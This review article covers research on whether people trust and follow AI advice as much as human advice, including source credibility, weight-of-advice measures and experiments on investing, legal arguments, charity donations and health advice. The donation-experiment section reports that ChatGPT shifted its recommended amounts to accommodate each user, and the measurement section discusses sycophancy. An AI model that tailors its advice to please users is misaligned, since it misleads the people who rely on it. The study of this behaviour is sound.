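# Trusting AI advice or human advice: how source credibility, closeness and the role of mentor shape influence

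## What does it mean to trust an adviser, and how is influence measured?

An adviser is a person or an AI system whose recommendation someone considers before deciding. Psychologists have studied human advisers since the mid-twentieth century. Early studies used persuasive articles and speeches, and later ones used laboratory tasks in which a person makes an estimate and then hears someone else's. Chatbots now also give advice on health, money, work and relationships, and researchers study them with much the same experiments. They took their terms and most of their measures from the earlier work on people, and these don't always suit AI advisers.

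Suppose a student in the last year of a degree has two job offers, one from a large engineering firm and one from a twelve-person start-up. A lecturer who has supervised the student for three years recommends the firm. The student pastes both contracts into a chatbot, which recommends the start-up. The student trusts the lecturer more, but can't find a flaw in the chatbot's argument about company shares, and signs with the start-up.

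In ordinary speech, "trust" covers several things. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to an adviser in the expectation that it is competent and well-meaning. The student has more of this trust in the lecturer. Reliance is behaviour, acting on an adviser's recommendation whatever one says about trusting it, and the student relied more on the chatbot. Persuasion is a change in belief, attitude or confidence that a message causes, and it may or may not have happened here. If the student had settled on the start-up before asking anyone, the signature matches the chatbot's advice but was not caused by it.

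Whether the student listened to the right adviser is a separate question. The lecturer may know the big firms well but not know what start-up shares are worth, and the chatbot may have got the contract wrong. Researchers use "calibration" to mean how well people's reliance on an adviser matches the adviser's accuracy. Judging it requires knowing how good the advice was, and nobody fully finds out for a job choice because the student experiences only one of the two careers.

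### Where trust, reliance and persuasion come apart

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured trust, persuasion and reliance in one experiment. They told 407 people about a fictional city that floods and a panel of experts who recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier. Participants voted on the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment, talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, then voted and rated their confidence again. The researchers counted a shift in confidence as persuasion and a changed vote as reliance, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Trust predicted both persuasion and reliance. But participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less and relied on it more.

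Reliance also comes in degrees. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight, but people who would ask an AI for advice about a job offer may still not let it accept the offer for them.

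Many studies blur these distinctions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has "trust" in its title, but its main measures are whether an adviser persuaded a participant to adopt its answer and how much the participant's confidence changed. Participants rated the adviser separately, in an exit survey. The thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* gives the usual justification for the long-standing habit of measuring trust by influence: people want to do well at the task, they do best by taking more advice from more trustworthy advisers, and so the amount of advice they take reveals their trust. That inference assumes that accuracy is their only motive. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) lists several others from earlier research, including emotional support, having one's own view validated, and sharing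 responsibility for the outcome. A student who follows the lecturer mainly to share the blame has relied on the lecturer without showing much trust in the lecturer's judgement.

### What makes a source credible

Source credibility is how expert, honest and well-meaning the receiver believes the source of a message to be. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the standard demonstration. Yale students in a history course read short articles on four current topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Students read the same text on each topic, but the source named at the end varied. For the submarine article, the source was either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

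Hovland and Weiss asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, straight after it and four weeks later. Among the 61 students who attended all three times, opinions shifted towards the source's position in a net 23.0% of cases (shifts towards it minus shifts away) when the source was credible, and 6.6% when it was distrusted. The source's name affected whether students accepted what they read but had little effect on how much they learned, as they answered an average of 3.36 out of four quiz items correctly for credible sources and 3.26 for distrusted ones.

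After four weeks the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, to roughly 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, to roughly 14%. Hovland and Weiss called this the sleeper effect and proposed that people stop connecting the content with the source that made them reject it. If that is right, most studies can overstate how much the source matters in the end, because they measure influence minutes after a conversation. Hovland and Weiss also noted that, without a neutral source for comparison, they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name added persuasive force or *Pravda*'s removed it. Any experiment that compares an "AI" label with a "human expert" label and has no unlabelled condition has the same problem.

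Hovland and his associates divided credibility into "expertness" and "trustworthiness", a definition quoted in *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising* (Mualla, 1986). Later researchers restored a third part, goodwill, which goes back to Aristotle. The page *Source Credibility Measures* reproduces James McCroskey and Jason Teven's 1999 questionnaire, which has six seven-point items for each part. Respondents rate their manager on scales such as "inexpert" to "expert", "honest" to "dishonest", and having or not having "my interests at heart". The page warns users not to add the three scores together. This matters for AI advisers because a chatbot might score high on competence and low on goodwill, and a single total would make it look like a moderately credible human. Even the goodwill score may be hard to interpret, because people who say that a chatbot cares about them may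 be describing its manner and not any motive.

In research on organisations, as Haran and Weisel describe it, trust rests on beliefs about competence, integrity and benevolence, which closely match expertise, honesty and goodwill. Social psychologists often use just two dimensions, competence and warmth. Expertise belongs to competence, while goodwill and usually honesty belong to warmth. Yazan and colleagues apply these two dimensions to chatbots, but they varied warmth through greetings, praise and emojis, which are signs of goodwill that a program can easily produce.

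Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of experiments, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), finds that in simple comparisons, more credible sources are usually more persuasive. It also finds conditions under which high credibility reduces persuasion, so we can't assume that a more credible source will be more persuasive without knowing how the person is processing the message.

### Weighing arguments or going by the speaker

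*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the best-known account of how people handle a message. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments that bear on an issue. People who elaborate a lot take the central route and judge the message by the quality of its arguments. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and where a person falls on it depends on motivation (whether the issue affects them) and ability (whether they know enough to follow the arguments and are free from distraction). The model also predicts that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better.

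*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the central claim on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every student heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam in one's main subject. Half were told that the exam might be introduced the next year, and the rest that it might be introduced in ten years, long after they had left. Half heard strong arguments supported by statistics, and the rest heard weak ones (for example, that a friend of the author had sat such an exam and now had a prestigious job). Half were told that the text came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and the rest that a class at a local high school had written it. When the exam could affect the students themselves, the quality of the arguments mattered more and the supposed author made no significant difference. When it couldn't,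 the author's expertise influenced them more than the arguments did. Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern for likeability, which changed opinions more only when the listener had little at stake.

On this account, the student with two job offers should be weighing arguments, because the choice of a first job matters so much to them. But Petty and Cacioppo add that even a highly motivated person may have to fall back on simple cues, such as source credibility, if they lack the ability to judge the message. If the decision depends on a clause about share options that the student can't assess, the student has to consider who is speaking instead, however much is at stake. People seek advice largely on matters they can't judge for themselves, so this case is probably common. It is also where epistemic dependence begins, which means holding a belief on an adviser's word without being able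 to check the reasons for it.

In the 1981 experiment, the strength of the arguments affected how qualified the speaker seemed more than the stated source did. Students rated the speaker's qualifications on an eleven-point scale. The ratings were 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the high-school class, compared with 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. This is particularly relevant to chatbots because a chatbot has no career as evidence of its expertise, and its text may have to serve as both the argument and the credential.

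### The judge-advisor experiment

Opinions about exams are hard to put on a common scale, so research on advice mostly uses the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is the person who makes the decision.

1. The judge answers a question with a number, for example the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees an adviser's estimate of the same number, often with a short description of the adviser.
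3. The judge gives a final estimate, sometimes with a payment for accuracy.

The usual score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the student guesses that the start-up job will pay 100 (in thousands of dollars) in ten years' time. The chatbot's estimate is 160, and the student's final estimate is 130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 30/60 = 0.5. Other final estimates would give these values:

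| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | ignored the advice |
| 130 | 0.5 | met it halfway |
| 160 | 1 | adopted it |
| 172 | 1.2 | overshot it |
| 88 | −0.2 | moved away from it |

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a poor adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the overall average as 39%. Findings on advice from computer programs are less settled. In some studies people shun algorithms (algorithm aversion), and in others they favour them (algorithm appreciation).

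Researchers often call these averages too low because they compare them with 0.5. If the start-up job ends up paying 140, the first guess is off by 40 and the advice by 20, but the halfway answer is off by only 10 because the two errors lie on opposite sides and partly cancel. Let *s* be the typical size of the judge's error and *a* the adviser's. If the errors are independent and neither party tends to guess too high or too low, giving the advice weight *w* produces an expected squared error of (1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*a*², which is smallest when *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²). The best weight is therefore 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, and close to zero when the adviser's is far larger. Whether a weight is too low or too high depends on how accurate each party is, so a person who gives a chatbot's advice a weight of 0.5 may be relying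 on it far too little or far too much.

### Where the measure fails

When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Haran and Weisel lost only about 1% of their cases this way, and the problem hardly matters when people estimate distances between cities. But it matters a good deal in studies of sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to affirm what the person already thinks or wants. If an adviser always agrees, the formula can't measure its influence, even though agreement can have an effect. Petty and Cacioppo cite evidence that people grow more confident in an attitude when others seem to share it. To detect that effect, an experimenter has to record confidence as well as the answer.

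The score is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, a final answer of 101 scores 0.5 and one of 103 scores 1.5, so a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. Researchers commonly recode scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. Such scores are rare, perhaps under 5% according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, but recoding them hides cases where a judge moves away from the advice out of dislike for the adviser. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose estimating the influence of advice with a regression instead of the ratio.

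Average weights can also mislead. Reanalysing earlier experiments, Himmelstein (2022) found that judges mostly ignore the advice, adopt it whole, or compromise. A mean weight of 0.5 might therefore come from everyone compromising, or from half the judges adopting the advice and half ignoring it. In the studies that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews, advice further from the first estimate got less weight, while Himmelstein found that people discounted advice that was too close as well as advice that was too far. A fair comparison between a human and an AI adviser therefore has to use the same estimates for both. If the chatbot's estimates are further from people's first estimates, its advice may get less weight for that reason rather than because it comes from a machine.

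*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) lists the usual tasks as estimating the calories in food, the dates of historical events and the distances between cities. Choosing between two jobs is different because it isn't a numerical estimate and has no correct answer to check against. Jones and colleagues come a little closer to that kind of decision with questions that have two possible answers, open conversation with the adviser, and a confidence rating before and after. Their questions still have correct answers, so they can judge whether people were right to listen.

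### What a mentor is made of

The lecturer differs from the chatbot in more than being human. A mentor is an adviser who the person believes has more experience, wishes them well, and has a continuing relationship with them. Experience and goodwill are parts of source credibility, but a continuing relationship is not. The McCroskey and Teven questionnaire has no item on how long the two have known each other or whether they will meet again. In real life the three occur together, so a survey showing that people prefer mentors to chatbots can't identify which of them is responsible. An experimenter can vary them one at a time, for example by using an expert stranger or a well-meaning friend who knows nothing about the industry.

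Experiments on human advisers suggest that the components of trust affect advice-taking differently. Haran and Weisel report a 2005 study by White in which benevolence increased advice-taking for emotionally difficult decisions, while expertise mattered for easier ones. Their own experiments isolate something close to goodwill. The adviser first played a trust game, in which one player holds 10 points and can pass some to a partner, the experimenter triples whatever is passed, and the partner decides how much to return. Participants then took more advice from advisers who had passed all 10 points than from those who had passed only one, although generosity with points is not evidence of skill at estimating. As a result, they made better use of good advice but also followed bad advice too far.

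Researchers mostly measure the relationship itself by perceived closeness, or how connected a person feels to an adviser. The common tool is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues introduced in 1992. It shows seven pairs of circles representing the self and the other, ranging from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and the respondent picks the pair that fits. The scale takes seconds to complete and works as easily for a chatbot as for a spouse. Because it measures only a feeling, a user can report heavy overlap with a program that keeps no memory of their last conversation.

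Social trust is a trait of the person taking advice, a general expectation that other people can be trusted. Researchers usually survey it by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with people. Some respondents take "most people" to mean neighbours, while others think of strangers. The trust game measures social trust through behaviour instead, since a player who passes points to a stranger is relying on that stranger to be fair. Haran and Weisel cite work showing that behaviour in the game is related to the common survey measures, though it also reflects attitudes to risk and equality. Neither the survey question nor the game involves machines.

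## Do people follow an AI's advice as readily as a person's?

Psychologists were comparing computer programs with human advisers years before chatbots appeared, and their results seemed to conflict. *Algorithm aversion*, published by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported that people gave more weight to an algorithm's judgement than to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

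The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because both results have conditions. The 2015 subtitle specifies that people had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which later definitions can leave out. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, define algorithm aversion simply as a reluctance to trust an AI's advice compared with a person's. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, describe the 2019 result as showing that people may favour algorithms when they think an algorithm suits the task.

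Other researchers looked for what makes people accept or reject an algorithm's advice. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones, but that this aversion in subjective tasks was weaker when the algorithm seemed more human. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people relied on an algorithm more if they could adjust its output slightly. Hou and Jung (2021) pointed to the experimenters' wording. They observed that participants accept a machine's advice in studies that describe it as powerful and competent, and reject it in studies that describe it as worse than a person. If they are right, the findings conflict partly because the studies described the machine differently.

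The results also differed partly because the studies measured different things. Some researchers asked people which adviser they would rather have, others asked for ratings, and others watched whether people changed a decision. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, describes a comparison in which stated preferences varied with what people had seen. Among people who had not seen any answers, 72% said they would not prefer one from an AI. The figure was 53% among people who read the answers and knew their sources, and 46% among people who read them without knowing the sources. Reading the answers made more difference than hiding the source. Asking people whether they want advice from an AI therefore partly measures how good they expect it to be.

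### Judging advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that sorts earlier experiments by what participants had to do. Bystanders, who only evaluated content from people and from AI, showed no significant preference. Decision-makers, who had to accept or refuse a recommendation, generally preferred human advice, a pattern the researchers call the "human superiority effect". For instance, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to follow it.

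The preference for human advice also depends on psychological distance, or how remote a decision feels from one's own life. It shrank when the decision had little personal relevance. So the student with two job offers might happily read a chatbot's view of a friend's contract but be warier of its view of their own.

The Association calls the human advantage strong, although the researchers' abstract describes only "a general trend". The Association recommends that organisations keep human advisers for high-stakes and emotionally sensitive matters and use AI for routine ones. That recommendation is about whose advice people will accept, and doesn't show that human advisers are right more often in sensitive matters. If they aren't, people who prefer them could miss good advice.

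Separating studies of bystanders from studies of decision-makers explains some of the old conflict, since the two kinds could disagree even if both were sound. But "accepting a recommendation" still covers both people who say they would follow a doctor's plan in an imaginary case and people who move their own money. If people favour human advisers because they have something at stake, the effect should be clearest in experiments where participants can gain or lose real money.

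### Investing on an AI's advice

The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The forecasts came from human analysts, AI systems or both together, and participants said they preferred the human analysts. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts.

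Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a news report in Russian. They first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. Participants then studied an investment, decided how much to put in, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change the amount. Their decisions affected how much real money they won or lost. In all three experiments, participants changed the amount about as much after advice from the AI as after advice from the human.

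*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two similar earlier experiments, one with 138 participants over 32 rounds of investing and the other with 578 participants over 26 rounds. In the first, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average was 56.78, slightly towards the human end. The average weight of advice was 0.43, close to the usual figure in advice experiments, and did not differ between AI and human advisers. The second experiment gave the same results.

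One explanation from Musso's results for why people can prefer one adviser but follow both equally is that they compare the two only when stating a preference. A participant who receives the AI's advice has no human recommendation to compare it with, only their own first guess. They can think an AI is worse than a financial adviser but still better than guessing alone. Consistent with this, participants' intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two sources did. According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes also suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with a particular piece of advice. For example, someone who worries about AI's effect on jobs may still find its investment suggestion sensible.

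Participants who strongly preferred human advisers gave human advice more weight, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. A mild preference, like the average participant's, made little difference. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) sums up both experiments by concluding that preference and the use of advice are "independent of each other", which seems too strong given the effect of strong preferences.

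Musso and Kappes also measured trust in one of the three newer experiments. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. Kappes connects this to a wider puzzle, that worry about AI is growing in Britain and the United States even as more people use it, and that younger people use it more than older people although they view it more negatively. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were profitable, so the experiments don't show whether the sceptics did well to follow them.

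### Persuaded by an adviser they rate lower

Aydin and Malle found a similar split when the advice was an argument rather than a number. They gave 196 people two dilemmas adapted from real court cases, one about granting parole and one about accepting an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for the decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and rated their support again. The text was identical except that it attributed the argument to either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor".

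In the parole case, an argument in favour raised support by 5.1 points and an argument against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, an argument in favour raised support by 8.8 points and an argument against lowered it by 7.3. These shifts were similar whether the adviser was an AI or a human. But participants approved less of the AI, rating it 54.1 out of 100 in the parole case, compared with 62.0 for the human (a gap that just missed statistical significance), and 49.1 compared with 59.0 in the insanity case. Participants' approval of the adviser had almost no correlation with how far their support shifted.

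In that design, each participant heard from only one kind of adviser and might have discounted the AI if a human had contradicted it. So in a second experiment, 211 people read one case and heard from both advisers, who took opposite sides. The AI still persuaded them as well as the human did, and the approval gaps were wider, at 11.5 points for parole and 23.3 for the insanity plea. Aydin and Malle also found that participants trusted the AI's competence and reliability slightly less than the human's (3.14 against 3.47) and its ethics, sincerity and goodwill much less (2.54 against 3.48). The AI's arguments were therefore as persuasive as the human's even though participants considered it a less credible source, slightly lower in expertise and much lower in honesty and goodwill.

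An experiment may find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. Aydin and Malle therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "a difference". In the second experiment, the data were about six times as likely if the type of adviser made no difference to persuasion as if it did. In the first, they were four times as likely for the parole case but only twice as likely for the insanity plea, which is weak evidence.

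Aydin and Malle suggest that people assess the content of advice separately from its source, so a person can be averse to an AI and persuaded by it at the same time. This fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that the source matters most when the reader has little at stake. Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake in a stranger's parole, but the word "AI" still didn't make the argument less persuasive. Perhaps they read carefully because the task was a short argument followed immediately by a question about it.

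### A live conversation with real money

In the experiments so far, the adviser delivers one message and the participant can't reply. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let participants talk with their adviser. Each participant entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no adviser. Those with an adviser also stated a non-binding amount before the chat. The final sample of 572 includes the people who served as advisers, so about 423 made a donation decision.

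| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Adviser's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Adviser's rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Words the adviser wrote per chat | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Chats in which the adviser named an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount named | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |

The gap in trustworthiness is large (*d* = 0.92), with the two averages almost one standard deviation apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about three times in four. Participants also found the AI's advice more convincing (*d* = 0.91) and of higher quality (*d* = 0.89).

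The AI was trusted more than the human advisers here, but less in Aydin and Malle's experiments. This is probably because Aydin and Malle gave both advisers the same text, whereas these advisers wrote their own. ChatGPT shared facts about the charity more often, and its odds of giving reasons for its recommendation were about ten times those of a human adviser. The human advisers were anonymous strangers who had no reason to know more about malaria charities than the people they were advising. Participants were probably rating how much useful material they received as well as the kind of adviser that sent it. A knowledgeable friend or a professional might have given much better advice than these strangers did in 64.5 words.

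The researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception, but only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with only those who believed it, the results for donations and nearly all the ratings stayed the same.

None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The data were about five times more likely if AI and human advice had the same effect on donations than if their effects differed. For AI advice against no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, and the people who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less on average, or about 15%. Maier and colleagues had suspected that a chatbot that tends to agree might give people excuses for keeping the money. A larger experiment might still find that AI advice lowers donations.

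The researchers explain the equal donations by saying that the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same thing. When they asked ChatGPT directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation the amounts it named averaged £36.7. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same pool of participants, and ChatGPT came to resemble them by accommodating each user's point of view. So researchers can't learn what advice a chatbot will give by asking it the question in isolation.

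This explains the similarity between the two advisers better than it explains the lack of any effect. Advisers named an amount in only 142 of the 294 chats, and those amounts were on average about £10 higher than what people went on to give, so participants probably hadn't simply adopted what they heard. Their first choice very strongly predicted their final one, which suggests that many had made up their minds before the chat began. An adviser also has no obvious claim to know better than they do how generous to be.

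"No difference" therefore covers two different results. Both advisers influenced people to a similar degree in the investment and legal experiments, but neither clearly influenced them in the donation experiment.

### Choosing whom to ask

In these experiments, researchers assigned the adviser. Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whom to ask, so a preference for a human or an AI can affect whose advice they hear even if it doesn't affect how much weight they give it. For example, a student who would find a lecturer and a chatbot equally persuasive may only ever consult one of them.

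Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering from human and AI sources, first without source labels and then with labels that were sometimes wrong, and talked about how they sought help. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They distrusted AI, which they described as prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but still used it heavily. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

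The students thus trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, and relied heavily on AI despite trusting it less. Pal and colleagues argue that trust follows from judgements about competence, while reliance follows from access, anonymity and the social cost of asking. If so, making an AI more accurate or more open about its errors would not reduce overuse, and praising teaching staff would not lead more students to consult them. Eight students from one field can't show how common the pattern is, and their reliance was self-reported. Still, the argument is a plausible explanation of why people use advisers they say they distrust.

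Experiments on embarrassment support part of that reasoning. MIT Sloan describes research in which people rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers on financial, technological, medical and career problems. Even when the researchers described both as comparably competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. This complicates the meta-analysis, which found people more receptive to AI when a decision felt remote from them. Embarrassing problems are very personal, but the fear of a human's judgement seems to outweigh other considerations.

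### Where one adviser has more influence

Some experiments find a difference in behaviour. Fu and Hanaki asked students in Japan to estimate what proportion of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or their peers. The students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates, which were better, and those who used them improved. But because the two sources gave different estimates, the students may not have been responding only to the name "ChatGPT".

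In a later round, linguistic experts' estimates received more weight than ChatGPT's, but less than ChatGPT's had received in the first round. Fu and Hanaki attribute this to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text. If they are right, any ranking of AI and human advisers may hold only for a particular task and year. They also separated whether students used the advice from how far they moved towards it. When the advice was further from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way.

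In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot steered people towards a particular fund more effectively than human advisers with a financial incentive did. The evidence on moral choices is divided. Maier and colleagues cite Leib and colleagues (2024), who found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did.

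| What researchers measured | Who came out ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred financial adviser | People | Antipov; Musso |
| Acceptance of a recommendation | People, less so for remote decisions | American Marketing Association |
| Approval and moral trust, with identical arguments | People | Aydin and Malle |
| Generosity in economic games | People | Babin and Chauhan |
| Trustworthiness after a live chat with a stranger or an AI | AI | Maier and colleagues |
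| Preferred adviser for an embarrassing problem | AI | MIT Sloan |
| Weight given to estimates from ChatGPT or from peers | AI | Fu and Hanaki |
| Choice of a fund that the adviser promoted | AI | Greubel and colleagues |
| Change in a real investment | No difference | Antipov; Musso |
| Change of opinion after a legal argument | No difference | Aydin and Malle |
| Donation from a real lottery prize | No difference | Maier and colleagues |

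Human advisers' advantage over AI appears mostly in what participants say they want or approve of, and some of it may be emotional. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on an investment advice service that combined AI with a human adviser, found that human involvement benefited customers largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. The paper describes the human presence as a peripheral cue, the kind of influence Petty and Cacioppo attributed to an expert or likeable speaker.

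## Does it matter whether the adviser is labelled an AI or a human expert?

In Aydin and Malle's experiments, the same legal argument persuaded people equally well whether it came from an "AI legal advisor" or a human one. Other researchers have used that design to study public policy, health and conspiracy theories, usually with larger samples, and their results conflict.

To isolate the effect of the source, experimenters give all participants the same text, randomly vary the named author, and compare how much each group's views change. Suppose a hundred students with job offers read the same paragraph about start-up shares, half of them under a chatbot's name and half under a careers adviser's. If the second group's views change more, the adviser's title has some influence of its own, but the result doesn't show that careers advisers write better advice, because none of them wrote the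 paragraph.

Good versions of the design also ask participants who they think wrote the text, since a label that nobody believes can't have much effect. Some add a group that sees no author label, a comparison that Hovland and Weiss lacked. In a live conversation, participants write different things and get different replies, so experimenters keep the chatbot's instructions the same rather than its words.

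### One policy message, three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated their support for one of four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes, from 0 to 100, then read a message of about 100 words in favour of it and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. One group was told that the author was an expert AI model trained in US policy, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third was not told who the author was.

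Gallegos and colleagues report that support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, but these differences were not statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the labels can't explain the result.

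The experiment rules out a large effect better than a small one. After adjustment, the human label's advantage over the AI label was 1.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points in the human label's favour to 0.80 in the AI label's. At the top of that range, the human label would increase the message's effect by nearly a third. Among people who believed their label, the advantage was 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older participants responded significantly less to the AI label than to the human one. The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. This comparison is more relevant to laws that require AI labels, since human-written text would normally carry no label.

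Both labels also included the word "expert". A plain "AI-generated" notice might do worse, and Gallegos and colleagues didn't test one.

### A debunking chatbot presented as an expert

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to conversation. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence over two rounds. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Within each group, the chatbot used either a neutral or a more human-sounding style.

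Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between labels or styles. The data favoured a model without the label and the style by more than 500,000 to one over a model that included both, along with every interaction between them and the type of belief. Because this comparison tested all those terms together, the ratio doesn't measure the evidence against a label effect alone.

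The word "expert" only implied a human. When participants in the expert group described the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that source effects may still matter in other settings.

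Earlier findings are mostly similar. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators influenced perceptions, attitudes and behaviour equally, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots.

### Advice from a nurse or a chatbot

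In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). The adviser was either a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They were also more inclined to think the person should follow the human nurse's advice. Describing the AI as a medical specialist gave it no advantage over ChatGPT.

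The researchers also varied the advice itself. Half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. Advice gained about as much credibility from matching expectations as from coming from a nurse, and matching expectations had the larger effect on whether participants would follow it.

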